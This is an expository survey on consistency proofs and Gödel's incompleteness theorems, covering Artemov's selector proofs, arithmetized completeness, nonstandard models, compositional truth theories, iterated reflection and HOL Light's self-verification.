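Artemov objects to Con(PA) because in nonstandard models its quantifier also covers nonstandard numbers, which don't code real proofs. He also points out that mathematicians already accept selector proofs, for example of complete induction. This is the principle that if every number has a property whenever all smaller numbers have it, then all numbers have it. PA has no single sentence for this principle, only one for each formula. The textbook claim that PA proves complete induction means that a recipe provides a proof of each of these sentences.

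*Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) accepts the argument and credits Artemov with vindicating Hilbert's plan to some extent. But Chow (2019), in *Forward*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, thought this kind of thing had long been known. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, posted to the same list that year, argued that Artemov's notion of consistency is very weak and comparable to Rosser's version, which many theories can prove of themselves.

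A much cruder selector shows why. Given x, it checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it proves C(x) by calculation. If so, it derives C(x) from that proof of 0 = 1. PA can verify that this selector always produces a proof of C(x). Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, shows that the same method works for any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic, including inconsistent theories.

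Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, determines exactly how much a selector proof establishes. Suppose that an algorithm can check F(x) for each x. Then PA proves that "for every x, PA proves F(x)" is equivalent to "if PA is consistent, then ∀xF(x)":

- Suppose that PA proves F(x) for every x, but some F(x) is false. PA also refutes this F(x) by calculation, so PA is inconsistent.
- Suppose that ∀xF(x) holds if PA is consistent, and take any x. If F(x) is true, PA proves it by calculation. If F(x) is false, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including F(x).

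When F(x) is C(x), the second statement becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". **So the formal part of Artemov's proof is equivalent to a tautology.** Gadsby doesn't take a side on whether it should count as a proof of consistency.

PA can have a selector proof of a theorem it can't prove, such as Goodstein's theorem. But Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). By Gadsby's equivalence, such a proof would let PA + Con(PA) prove its own consistency.

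Artemov agrees that the crude selector doesn't prove consistency. He requires the selector to come from a genuine informal argument that D contains no contradiction. In a follow-up on the mailing list, someone signing as Riki objected that this informal argument only proves an informal version of the same weak statement. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Artemov replies that the Gödelian position also depends on an informal judgement, since we need one to recognize that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's sentence doesn't. He adds that the informal argument establishes consistency, while the formal proof only checks that the argument uses nothing beyond PA.

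Under this reply, the whole case depends on the informal argument, which relies on the axioms of PA. In the 2024 version, the selector uses D to prove the lines of D. If D ended in 0 = 1, the selector would still produce a "proof" that D doesn't end in 0 = 1. The argument therefore gives someone who doubts PA no new reason to trust it. Artemov himself writes that the value of such a proof depends on how much we already trust the theory.

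Artemov's work clarifies what the second incompleteness theorem excludes. He calls a selector proof compact if all the proofs it produces use axioms from one fixed finite part of PA. PA can prove that this finite part is sound, so a compact selector proof of C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on would yield a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which the theorem rules out. Artemov's selector needs more and more axioms as the proofs it examines become more complex. Grobner extends the construction to ZF, where the selector finds the axioms used in a given proof D and then relies on ZF's proof that those axioms are consistent. He takes this to show that a theory can have a single procedure that produces a proof for every case without having a single proof that covers them all, and he doesn't regard it as a challenge to Gödel's theorem.

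## Building models of a theory inside the theory

PA can't prove that it has a model, because it would then prove its own consistency. But it can prove that it has one *if* it is consistent, and it can describe that model in full. This is a case of the arithmetized completeness theorem: **for every theory T, PA proves that if T is consistent, then certain arithmetical formulas define a model of T and truth in that model.**

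David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first version in 1939. As Dean explains in *Incompleteness via paradox and completeness*, they started with a formula that the axioms of logic don't refute and showed how to replace its predicate symbols with arithmetical formulas so that the result is true of the natural numbers. T therefore doesn't have to be about numbers. For example, if ZFC is consistent, some arithmetical formula E(x, y) makes every axiom of ZFC true when we take the "sets" to be natural numbers and read "x is a member of y" as E(x, y).

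### The construction

The proof carries out Henkin's construction inside arithmetic. *Topics in Nonstandard Arithmetic 10* divides it into four steps:

1. **Add witnesses.** For each formula φ(x), add a new constant c and the axiom ∃xφ(x) → φ(c), so that c names an example of φ if there is one. Do the same for formulas that contain the new constants, and so on. No other axiom mentions c when we add it, so the new axioms don't lead to a contradiction unless T already did.
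2. **Form the tree of choices.** List all the sentences of the enlarged language. The tree branches at each sentence: the left branch adds the sentence, and the right branch adds its negation. Keep a branch only as long as its choices are consistent with T and the witness axioms. At least one of the two continuations of a consistent branch is consistent, so the tree never ends.
3. **Take the leftmost path.** Go left whenever the tree allows it, and otherwise go right. The resulting path contains every sentence or its negation. It is consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of its sentences.
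4. **Read off the model.** The elements are the constants, and c and d count as the same element if the sentence c = d is on the path. In the same way, the path determines sums, products and every other relation.

Tarski's definition determines which sentences are true in a given structure, whereas Henkin's construction starts with the sentences and builds a structure to fit them. We must then check that a sentence is true in this structure exactly when it is on the path. This requires the witnesses, because without them the path could contain ∃xφ(x) together with ¬φ(c) for every constant c.

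Numbers can code finite sets of choices and finite proofs, so PA can define the path with a formula H(x) without assuming that T is consistent. PA does need that assumption to prove that H obeys Tarski's clauses and is true of every axiom of T, because if T is inconsistent, the tree stops at some level and has no infinite path.

The truth definition H is important to the result because it lets PA express in a single sentence that infinitely many axioms are true in the model. If PA only had formulas for the model's elements, sums and products, we could still translate any given sentence into a statement about the model. But as *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) points out, PA would have no straightforward way to express that infinitely many axioms are true there.

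### Why Tarski's theorem still holds

When T is PA, H defines truth for arithmetical sentences of every complexity. Tarski's theorem allows this because H defines truth in the constructed model M, not in the host model, where we carry out the construction. Let L be the liar sentence for H, so that L is equivalent to ¬H(⌜L⌝). Then L is true in the host exactly when it is false in M, so the two models never satisfy exactly the same sentences.

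If the host is ℕ, L is true in exactly one of ℕ and M. Both are models of PA, so PA neither proves nor refutes L, which gives another proof of the first incompleteness theorem. In the 1950s, Georg Kreisel and Hao Wang used the arithmetized completeness theorem to turn other paradoxes, such as Russell's, into undecided sentences. Dean notes that their sentences have both a Σ2 and a Π2 form, whereas Gödel's sentence is Π1.

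The construction needs an arithmetical formula that defines the axioms of T. By Tarski's theorem, no such formula exists for the set of all true arithmetical sentences, so we can't build a model that agrees with ℕ by taking T to be that set.

### The host's numbers come first

If T extends PA, the host can define a map from its own numbers into M. The map sends 0 to the 0 of M, and n + 1 to the successor of wherever it sends n. M therefore begins with a copy of the host, and any other elements of M are larger than everything in the copy, so M is called an end extension of the host. M must have other elements, because otherwise it would be a copy of the host and agree with it on every sentence.

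A bounded quantifier ranges only over numbers below a given one, so a Δ0 formula about the host's numbers has the same truth value in M as in the host. If a Π1 sentence is false in the host, its counterexample there is also a counterexample in M. So any Π1 sentence true in M is true in the host.

It follows that **if ZF proves a Π1 sentence, PA + Con(ZF) proves it too**. Inside any model M of PA + Con(ZF), we can build a model of ZF whose natural numbers form an end extension of M. Since ZF proves the Π1 sentence, it is true of these numbers, and so it is also true in M. The sentence is therefore true in every model of PA + Con(ZF), so PA + Con(ZF) proves it by the completeness theorem. For example, if someone proved Goldbach's conjecture in ZF, it could also be proved in PA with the one extra assumption that ZF is consistent.

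### A model in which PA is inconsistent

By the second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, then so is PA + ¬Con(PA), and PA proves this conditional. PA + Con(PA) therefore proves that PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, so it can build a model of PA in which ¬Con(PA) is true.

To see what this model looks like, let T be PA, and let c be the witness for "x codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Put ¬Con(PA) first on the list of sentences and c = 0 second. The tree then begins with these branches, from left to right:

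| Choices | Consistent with PA and the witness axioms? |
|---|---|
| ¬Con(PA), c = 0 | no, because 0 doesn't code a proof |
| ¬Con(PA), c ≠ 0 | yes |
| Con(PA), c = 0 | yes |
| Con(PA), c ≠ 0 | yes |

The leftmost path starts with ¬Con(PA) and c ≠ 0. When it reaches the sentences c = 1, c = 2 and so on, it rejects them all, because PA can check that none of these numbers codes a proof of 0 = 1. In the resulting model M, c is therefore larger than every ordinary number. **The "proof of a contradiction" in M is this nonstandard number, which codes no real proof.**

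In M, c still codes a sequence of lines that ends in 0 = 1, and each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. But at least one of these "axioms" must be nonstandard. Suppose they were all real axioms of PA, and let n be the position of the last one in the list of PA's axioms. Then n is an ordinary number, and Con(PAₙ) is false in M. But PA proves Con(PAₙ) for every ordinary n, so Con(PAₙ) is also true in M, which is a contradiction. The "proof" therefore relies on something like an induction axiom for a formula with infinitely many symbols.

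Since PA is inconsistent in M, the sentences "PA proves Goldbach's conjecture" and "PA refutes Goldbach's conjecture" are both true there. M is still coherent. Every theorem of PA is true in M, and M gives the correct result for every calculation with ordinary numbers.

The same construction doesn't work for PA inside M, because Con(PA) is false in M and the tree for PA stops at some nonstandard level. But Con(PAₙ) is true in M for every ordinary number n, and no formula is true in M of exactly the ordinary numbers, so Con(PAₙ) is also true in M for some nonstandard n. Applying the construction to PAₙ for such an n gives a model that satisfies the first n axioms, which include all the real axioms of PA. So M contains a description of a real model of PA. "PA has no model" is still true in M because no model described in M also satisfies all the nonstandard axioms.

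The same thing happens in set theory. Every model of ZFC has an element that is itself a model of ZFC, even when "ZFC is inconsistent" is true in the larger model. Hamkins and Yang report this result, which they learned from Brice Halimi, in *Satisfaction is not absolute* (2013).

PA can even build a model of itself without assuming its own consistency. The construction uses Feferman's unusual description of the axioms, for which PA proves the corresponding consistency sentence. Henk explains in *A new perspective on the arithmetical completeness of GL* that this doesn't contradict the second theorem because, for each axiom of PA, PA proves that the axiom is true in the model, but it can't prove the single statement that they all are.

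Some end extensions have much stronger properties. In *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end extension*, Hamkins (2022) proves that every countable model of PA has an end extension that is also a model of PA and in which each element is the only one that satisfies some formula. A formula can therefore single out any nonstandard number in a countable model, however arbitrary it seems, once the model is suitably extended.

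### Proving the second theorem with models

By the completeness theorem, a theory is consistent exactly when it has a model. We can therefore state the second incompleteness theorem for set theory in terms of models: if set theory is consistent, it doesn't prove that it has a model. Jech's *On Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (1994) gives a very short proof.

Suppose that set theory is consistent and proves that it has a model. The proof uses finitely many axioms. Let F be a finite set of axioms that contains these and is strong enough to define "model" and "true in". From here on, "model" means a model of F. Write M < N if M is one of the models in N. A sentence is true in M exactly when "M satisfies this sentence" is true in N. If M < N and N < K, then M < K. Since F proves that a model exists, for every model N there is a model M < N.

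The diagonal lemma gives a sentence A that is equivalent to "A is false in some model". So A is true in a model N exactly when A is false in some model M < N.

1. Some model makes A false. To find one, take any model. If A is true in it, then A is false in some model below it. Let M be a model in which A is false.
2. A is true in every model below M, because otherwise A would be true in M.
3. Take some K < M. By step 2, A is true in K, so A is false in some J < K.
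4. But J < M, so A is true in J by step 2. This is a contradiction.

The sentence A corresponds to Gödel's G, with "true in every model" in place of "provable". Jech uses a finite set of axioms because a finite list that we can write down is the same in every model, whereas a model with nonstandard numbers can have extra "axioms" of ZFC.

Jech also sketches how to adapt the argument to PA, using an extension of PA that can prove the completeness theorem. Berarducci and Mamino (2021), in *Provability Logic: models within models in Peano Arithmetic*, work in PA itself. PA can't quantify over all models, but it can quantify over those with a Σ2 truth definition, because the partial truth predicate for Σ2 formulas allows a single number to code such a model. Berarducci and Mamino define □φ as "φ is true in every model of PA with a Σ2 truth definition". By Tarski's theorem, ℕ isn't one of these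 models.

They verify the derivability conditions for this new □ as follows:

- **D1.** Suppose that PA doesn't prove □φ. Then □φ is false in some model X of PA. In X, some element codes a model of PA in which φ is false. The ordinary sentences that are true in the coded model describe a real model of PA, and φ is false in it. So PA doesn't prove φ.
- **D2.** If φ → ψ and φ are both true in every such model, then so is ψ.
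- **D3.** This is the argument for D1, carried out inside PA. It shows that if one model with a Σ2 truth definition contains a second, then the second also has such a definition from the outside. Most of the work goes into nonstandard formulas, which can have infinitely many free variables.

The usual argument then shows that PA neither proves nor refutes "PA has a model with a Σ2 truth definition". This sentence is equivalent to Con(PA) by the arithmetized completeness theorem, but Berarducci and Mamino never use that fact. Their statement of the theorem doesn't depend on any definition of a formal proof.

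Models of PA + ¬Con(PA) contain nonstandard numbers, but the existence of such numbers doesn't fully explain the second theorem, because versions for stronger theories apply to models without them. An ω-model of second-order arithmetic is a model whose natural numbers are exactly the ordinary ones. *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (2026) discusses Steel's theorem that a suitable theory with an ω-model can't prove that it has one. Lutz and Walsh proved similar results for models that must also be correct about certain statements that quantify over sets of numbers.

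### Models of PA arranged in a tree

Henk takes the trees for GL, the logic of provability, and replaces their abstract points with models of PA. A model M is above a model N if N can define M together with a truth definition that makes all the axioms of PA true, including any nonstandard ones in N. As in the original trees, **□φ is true in N exactly when φ is true in every model above N**:

- If □φ is true in N, then φ follows in N from axioms that are all true in M. Proofs preserve truth, so φ is true in M.
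- If □φ is false in N, then PA + ¬φ is consistent in N. By the arithmetized completeness theorem, N can define a model of PA + ¬φ, and this is a model above N in which φ is false.

The truth definition is essential. Without it, every model would be above itself, because every model trivially defines itself. Then □φ → φ would be true in every model of PA for every sentence φ, which contradicts Löb's theorem. With the truth definition, no model is above itself, because by Tarski's theorem no model can define its own truth.

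The models with no model above them are the models of PA + ¬Con(PA). In this picture, the second incompleteness theorem means that if any models are above N, at least one of them has no model above it.

For every finite tree of the kind used for GL, Henk finds nonstandard models of PA that match its points, so that a model and its matching point satisfy the same formulas of GL. Solovay's theorem follows immediately. However, the construction relies on the self-referring sentences from Solovay's proof, so Henk presents it as a new perspective rather than an independent proof.

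### Same numbers, different truths

Set theory can define arithmetical truth, so every model of set theory contains a set of natural numbers and a set of the sentences that are true of them. Hamkins and Yang show that, surprisingly, every consistent extension of ZFC has two models with the same natural numbers, addition and multiplication but different arithmetical truths. Some sentence σ is true of these numbers according to one model and false according to the other.

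1. Take a countable model M₁ whose natural numbers include nonstandard ones. By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula defines the set of sentences that are true in M₁.
2. So no finite list of arithmetical formulas can separate the true sentences of M₁ from the false ones. M₁ also has a property called saturation, which ensures that if we can satisfy every finite part of certain lists of conditions, we can satisfy the whole list. There are therefore a true sentence σ and a false sentence τ in M₁ whose codes have exactly the same arithmetical properties.
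3. The numbers of M₁ have a symmetry that preserves sums and products and moves the code of τ to the code of σ.
4. Make a copy M₂ of M₁ in which each number takes the place of the one that the symmetry moves to it. M₂ has the same numbers, sums and products as M₁. But σ has taken the place of τ, so it is false in M₂.

The sentence σ is nonstandard, so nobody could write it down. The two models agree about every standard sentence, because Tarski's clauses reduce it in finitely many steps to equations and inequalities. Since they disagree about σ, they must also contain different sets of numbers. If M₁ contained the set of sentences that are true in M₂, induction in M₁ would show that this set is the same as M₁'s own set of true sentences.

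The same method produces other disagreements. Two models can have the same numbers and the same sums but different products, because addition doesn't define multiplication. They can also agree on all arithmetical truths but disagree about sentences that mention arithmetical truth. Under a fairly weak additional assumption about large infinite sets, they can share a level Vδ of the set-theoretic hierarchy but disagree about whether it is a model of ZFC.

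Hamkins and Yang use these results to argue against a common view of arithmetic. Feferman wrote that our conception of the natural numbers is completely clear, and "thence all arithmetical statements are definite". Hamkins and Yang dispute this inference. In their view, believing that arithmetical truth is definite means believing in a definite set of numbers, the codes of the true sentences. This goes beyond believing that the numbers themselves are definite and needs its own justification.

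Roman Kossak objected that σ changes its meaning between the two models, since σ in M₂ plays exactly the role that τ plays in M₁. Hamkins and Yang reply that σ has the same symbols in the same order in both models, and its quantifiers range over the same numbers. They also describe an example, due to Jim Schmerl, in which no symmetry of the numbers turns one model's set of truths into the other's, so the disagreement is harder to explain as a change of labels.

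A more obvious objection is that all of these models contain nonstandard numbers, and the actual natural numbers don't. Hamkins and Yang answer that this begs the question, since appealing to the standardness of the numbers assumes more than that they are definite. The same model of arithmetic can also be standard in one model of set theory and nonstandard in another.

They are right that Feferman's inference needs this extra premise. But we can hardly do without it, because we need the concept of an ordinary finite number to say what a sentence or a proof is. Someone who doubts that this concept is definite should also doubt that "PA is consistent" has a definite meaning. If we accept the concept, we can prove, by induction on the complexity of sentences, that models with the same numbers agree about every real sentence. This proof treats "true in this model" as a definite property, so it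 won't persuade a determined sceptic. But the theorem's method can't produce an example of a sentence of ordinary arithmetic whose truth is indefinite.

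## Describing a theory's truth from a stronger theory

A metatheory is a theory in which we reason about another theory, the object theory. PA can serve as its own metatheory for many questions about proofs, but not for questions about arithmetical truth in general. Set theory can define arithmetical truth and prove that PA is sound, but it assumes far more than these tasks require. We can assume less by keeping PA and adding one new predicate, True(x), with axioms that describe how truth behaves. This doesn't conflict with Tarski's theorem, because True isn't a formula of arithmetic and its axioms apply only to sentences that don't contain it.

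### Adding a truth predicate to PA

The most obvious axioms are the T-biconditionals True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for all arithmetical sentences φ. Adding them to PA doesn't let us prove anything new about numbers. A proof uses only finitely many of them, and we can define truth for finitely many sentences in arithmetic by listing the cases. If we replace True with this definition throughout the proof, we get a proof in PA.

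The T-biconditionals don't prove much about truth either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) explains that they imply, for each particular sentence, that either it or its negation is true, but, as Tarski noticed, they don't imply the general statement that this holds for every sentence.

We can get such general statements by turning each of Tarski's clauses into an axiom about True. For example, the clause for ∧ becomes "for all arithmetical sentences φ and ψ, φ ∧ ψ is true exactly when φ and ψ are both true". The clause for ∀ becomes "for every arithmetical formula χ(x), ∀xχ(x) is true exactly when χ(n) is true for every number n".

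PA has an induction axiom for every formula of arithmetic, and we can choose whether to add induction axioms for formulas that contain True. The theory without these extra axioms is called CT⁻ (for "compositional truth"), and the theory with all of them is called CT.

**CT⁻ is a conservative extension of PA**, so every arithmetical sentence it proves is already a theorem of PA. Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan published this result in 1981. *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (2019) sketches a later proof, which starts with any model M₀ of PA and enlarges it until True has a suitable interpretation:

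1. Take finitely many formulas in M₀, some of which may be nonstandard. Give arbitrary truth values to those whose parts aren't on the list (except equations and inequalities, which get their correct values), and calculate the rest with Tarski's clauses.
2. By compactness, M₀ has an extension M₁ with a predicate that obeys the clauses for all the formulas in M₀ at once. We can choose M₁ so that it agrees with M₀ on every arithmetical statement about the elements of M₀.
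3. M₁ may contain new nonstandard formulas. Repeat the process for these, keeping the old truth values, and so on. The union of all these models satisfies every axiom of CT⁻ and the same arithmetical sentences as M₀.

Every arithmetical sentence that CT⁻ proves is already provable in PA. If one weren't, we could start with a model of PA in which it is false and get a contradiction. Graham Leigh's *Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination* (2013) proves this without models, by removing detours from proofs, as Gentzen did.

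In some models of CT⁻, True holds of the sentence 0 ≠ 0 ∨ 0 ≠ 0 ∨ ... ∨ 0 ≠ 0, where the number of disjuncts, *a*, is nonstandard. This doesn't violate the clause for ∨. The disjunction with *a* disjuncts is true because the one with *a* − 1 disjuncts is true, which is true because the one with *a* − 2 is, and so on without ever reaching a standard number of disjuncts. Induction for formulas that contain True would rule this out, but CT⁻ doesn't have it.

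### Proving that PA is sound

CT does have this induction and proves that every theorem of PA is true. A line of a proof with free variables counts as true when it is true for all values of those variables.

1. Every logical axiom is true. For φ → (ψ → φ), this follows directly from the clause for →. Some axioms with quantifiers also require induction on the complexity of φ.
2. The axioms of Q are true. There are only finitely many, and CT proves the T-biconditional for each.
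3. Every induction axiom is true. Take any formula φ(x), and suppose that φ(0) is true and that φ(n + 1) is true whenever φ(n) is. By induction on n, φ(n) is true for every n, so ∀xφ(x) is true.
4. Modus ponens preserves truth, by the clause for →.
5. By induction on the number of lines, every line of every proof in PA is true.

Since 0 = 1 isn't true, PA doesn't prove it, so CT proves Con(PA).

PA proves in a similar way that each finite set of its axioms is consistent, but it can only use partial truth predicates, each of which applies to sentences up to a fixed complexity. CT's predicate True applies to arithmetical sentences of every complexity, so CT can cover all the axioms and all the proofs at once.

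CT proves much more than Con(PA). It has the same arithmetical theorems as ACA, a version of second-order arithmetic in which every formula without quantifiers over sets defines a set. To translate from ACA to CT, we replace each set with a formula φ that has one free variable, and "n belongs to the set" with "φ(n) is true".

### The least addition that is enough

The proof above only needs induction for fairly simple formulas that contain True. Logicians have looked for the weakest addition to CT⁻ that still proves the soundness of PA:

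| Addition to CT⁻ | Does the result prove Con(PA)? |
|---|---|
| Every induction axiom of PA is true | no |
| If some disjunct is true, the disjunction is true | no |
| If a disjunction is true, some disjunct is true | yes |
| Whatever follows from true sentences by propositional logic is true | yes |
| Induction for formulas that contain True and have only bounded quantifiers | yes |
| Every instance of a propositional tautology is true | unknown |

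All the additions marked "yes" produce the same theory, CT₀. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that every extension of CT⁻ that logicians have studied for its own sake is either conservative over PA or at least as strong as CT₀. Non-conservative theories weaker than CT₀ exist, but all known examples are artificial.

In 2011, a privately circulated paper claimed that CT⁻ remains conservative if we add *disjunctive correctness*, the principle that a disjunction of any length is true exactly when one of its disjuncts is. Other logicians found a gap in the proof in 2013. In *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction*, Enayat and Pakhomov (2018) then proved the claim false by showing that adding disjunctive correctness to CT⁻ gives exactly CT₀. *The two halves of disjunctive correctness* (2021) shows that adding only "every true disjunction has a true disjunct" is enough to give CT₀.

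To see how a principle about "or" can do the work of induction, take a proof with lines φ₀ to φₖ, and let σ(x) be the disjunction

(x = 0 ∧ φ₀) ∨ (x = 1 ∧ φ₁) ∨ ... ∨ (x = k ∧ φₖ).

By disjunctive correctness, σ(n) is true exactly when φₙ is true. So if the arithmetical induction axiom for σ(x) is true, we can use it instead of induction for a formula that contains True.

Enayat and Pakhomov prove that disjunctive correctness makes all the induction axioms true. Suppose the axiom for some formula ψ is false. Then there are numbers for which ψ is false, but no smallest one. Enayat and Pakhomov attach a truth definition to each of these numbers, so that each definition covers statements about the definitions attached to smaller numbers. Truth according to all these definitions then satisfies the derivability conditions D1, D2 and D3. But 0 = 1 is provably not true in this sense, so by the second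 incompleteness theorem the supposition leads to a contradiction.

These results matter for deflationism, the view that truth has no explanatory power of its own. Several philosophers have argued that a deflationist's theory of truth should be conservative, since otherwise truth helps establish new facts about numbers. A deflationist can reply that CT's extra strength comes from induction, which is a principle about numbers rather than truth. This reply is less convincing for disjunctive correctness, which looks like a basic fact about truth and doesn't mention induction.

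### Uniform reflection

"Everything PA proves is true" requires the predicate True. The closest we can get in the language of arithmetic is *uniform reflection*, which has an axiom for every formula φ(x):

∀x(Prov(⌜φ(x)⌝) → φ(x)).

Here ⌜φ(x)⌝ is the code of the sentence we get by putting the numeral for x into φ. CT proves all of these axioms.

Uniform reflection is stronger than the schema □φ → φ for sentences, as Goodstein's theorem shows. PA proves "for every n, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence starting from n reaches 0". Uniform reflection then lets us conclude that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, which is Goodstein's theorem.

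Adding the schema □φ → φ for sentences φ to PA, where □φ means that PA proves φ, isn't enough to prove Goodstein's theorem. If PA proves φ, then it also proves □φ → φ. If PA doesn't prove φ, then ¬□φ is a true Π1 sentence that implies □φ → φ. Every instance of the schema therefore follows from PA and true Π1 sentences, which together don't prove Goodstein's theorem.

PA with uniform reflection is sound, but it doesn't prove its own consistency. We can add uniform reflection for this new theory and repeat the process. The union of the theories from all the finite rounds has the same arithmetical theorems as CT₀. Round ω + 1 adds uniform reflection for that union, and we can continue through larger ordinals.

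An algorithm must still be able to recognise the axioms, so it needs a computable description of the ordinal that counts the rounds. This description can be a program that arranges natural numbers in an order of that length. For example, the order 1, 2, 3, ..., 0 has length ω + 1. But many programs describe the same ordinal, and the resulting theory can depend on which program we choose.

### Turing's and Feferman's completeness theorems

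Turing studied such sequences of theories in 1939, using reflection for sentences. He proved that **for every true Π1 sentence, some description of ω + 1 leads to a theory that proves it**. Suppose, for example, that Goldbach's conjecture is true:

1. Describe a theory U as the union of infinitely many stages. Stage n is PA after n rounds of reflection, unless some even number up to n is a counterexample to the conjecture. In that case, stage n is U together with reflection for U. The diagonal lemma allows this description to refer to itself.
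2. If there is a counterexample, then U contains reflection for U, so U proves its own consistency and is inconsistent. PA can prove this.
3. PA therefore proves that if U is consistent, Goldbach's conjecture is true.
4. Adding reflection for U gives a theory that proves U is consistent. This theory therefore proves the conjecture.

Since we assumed that Goldbach's conjecture is true, it has no counterexamples, so U is the union of the finite rounds and step 4 is round ω + 1. But we can't know that this description of U is correct unless we know that the conjecture is true. If it were false, the same steps would still produce a "proof" of it, but in an inconsistent theory.

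Turing conjectured that his method reaches every true arithmetical sentence. Feferman refuted this in 1962. Goodstein's theorem is a counterexample, because every round of reflection for sentences only adds consequences of true Π1 sentences. But Feferman also proved that Turing's conjecture holds for uniform reflection: **for every true arithmetical sentence, some description of an ordinal leads to a theory that proves it.**

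Feferman's proof is notoriously difficult. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a much simpler one. Its main idea is to turn the sentence into an order that has no infinite descending sequence exactly when the sentence is true. For the twin prime conjecture, we can do this as follows:

1. For each number x, search for a pair of twin primes above x. Make a block with one item for each step of the search, and put later steps before earlier ones. Arrange the blocks in the order x = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
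2. If the conjecture is true, every search ends and every block is finite, so the whole order has length ω. If it is false, some search never ends, and its block is an infinite descending sequence.
3. PA can therefore derive the conjecture from transfinite induction along this order. This is the principle that if an item has a property whenever all earlier items have it, then every item has it.
4. Uniform reflection along the order proves this principle. At an item b, we can use reflection for the theories at earlier items. These prove the principle up to each item c before b, and reflection turns "for every c, the principle is provable up to c" into "for every c, the principle holds up to c". PA uses Löb's theorem to show that this works at every item, even though it may not be able to prove that the order has no infinite descending sequence.

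One more round of reflection after the whole order proves the conjecture, so ω + 1 rounds are enough if the conjecture is true. For more complex sentences, Feferman's proof needs ordinals up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues lower this bound to ωⁿ + 1 for true Π2n+1 sentences, and show that ωⁿ rounds aren't always enough.

As in Turing's proof, the problem is that we would have to know that our order has no infinite descending sequence, which amounts to knowing that there are infinitely many twin primes. Feferman stressed that we learn little from such results about how we could come to know arithmetical truths.

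We could try to avoid this by choosing one series of ordinal descriptions in advance and using it for every sentence. Feferman showed that some such series lead to every arithmetical truth. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that no formula with a single "there is a set of numbers" in front of an arithmetical formula can define any of them. A formula of this form can define arithmetical truth, so defining such a series is harder than defining arithmetical truth itself.

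Reflection is more informative when we use natural descriptions of ordinals, which don't encode answers to unrelated questions. The number of rounds of reflection needed to reach a theory is then a useful measure of its strength.

### Does accepting PA commit us to its soundness?

Many logicians think that anyone who accepts PA should also accept reflection for it. According to the *implicit commitment thesis*, accepting a theory commits us to its soundness, even though the theory doesn't prove that it is sound. On this view, accepting PA plus reflection commits us to reflection for that stronger theory, and so on.

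The thesis can't be right for every consistent theory. In *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, Halbach (2026) gives the example of PA + ¬Con(PA), which becomes inconsistent if we add the statement that it is consistent. Halbach objects to restricting the thesis to sound theories because people must be able to tell whether it applies to the theory they accept. He also discusses the "overthinking objection", that the thesis could prevent us from accepting a reasonable theory just because repeated reflection on it eventually leads to a contradiction.

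The usual argument for the thesis is that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, so all the theorems are true. CT makes this argument precise. Besides PA and Tarski's clauses, the argument needs something like induction for formulas that contain True, because CT⁻, which lacks that induction, is conservative over PA. People who accept induction because they think it holds for every property of numbers will accept this too, but people who accept only the induction axioms of PA don't have to. So the dispute is partly about what it means to accept PA.

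Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, tries to avoid the concept of truth. Suppose you have a mathematical reason to doubt the claim "if the theory proves φ, then φ" for some theory. Then there is a plausible scenario in which the theory proves φ but φ is false. Some axiom must also be false in that scenario, so you have a mathematical reason to doubt the axioms too.

This argument assumes that whatever we can prove from true axioms is true. Halbach points out that showing this is not trivial, and that logicians have made bad mistakes in formulating systems of proof. In reply to a similar worry, Brauer says that people can have good reasons for a belief without being able to spell them out. But his argument supports reflection only for sentences, and only for theories that are mathematically certain. He doubts that it extends to weaker kinds of justification, because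 it would then imply that nobody can be justified in believing an inconsistent theory, yet Gottlob Frege arguably was justified in believing his axioms before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

Walter Dean objects to the thesis because some views of mathematics justify one theory and nothing stronger. For example, Daniel Isaacson holds that PA captures exactly what we can learn from our understanding of the natural numbers alone, and William Tait's account of finitism supports only a theory weaker than PA. Brauer answers that Tait's finitists can't recognise a description of their whole theory as something they accept, so his version of the thesis doesn't apply to them. He concedes that Isaacson's view undermines the fully general thesis, but defends a weaker version for people like us.

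*The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core* proposes a compromise: accepting a theory commits us only to a fixed set of minimal soundness principles. People who regard a theory as complete in itself can accept these principles without having to accept full reflection.

### Proof assistants that verify themselves

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs, so an error in it could make it accept a false statement as proved. Its developers would like to use it to prove its own correctness, but the second incompleteness theorem limits what such a proof can show.

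HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic, which allows variables for functions and sets as well as for individuals. It only accepts theorems that come from a kernel of about 400 lines of code. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light to prove two results about a detailed model of this kernel:

- **HOL Light proves that its logic is consistent without the axiom of infinity.** This axiom is the only one that requires infinitely many individuals. Without it, we can interpret the logic with a single individual and two truth values. Every type of object we can build from these is finite, and the whole hierarchy of types fits into one infinite set.
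- **HOL Light with one extra axiom proves that the full logic is consistent.** If there are infinitely many individuals, the hierarchy contains sets of them, sets of those sets, and so on. HOL Light can't prove that any set is large enough to hold all of these, so the extra axiom states that one exists. In ZF, the level Vω+ω of the set-theoretic hierarchy is large enough.

Neither result contradicts the second incompleteness theorem, because the metatheory is stronger than the object theory in both cases. Both results still cover the most common kind of bug. Harrison explains that almost all implementation errors in this family of programs involved renaming variables and led to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity.

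For example, consider a function that takes a truth value x and returns a different variable, also named x, whose type we haven't yet chosen. If we choose "truth value" as that type without renaming one of the variables, the function wrongly returns its input.

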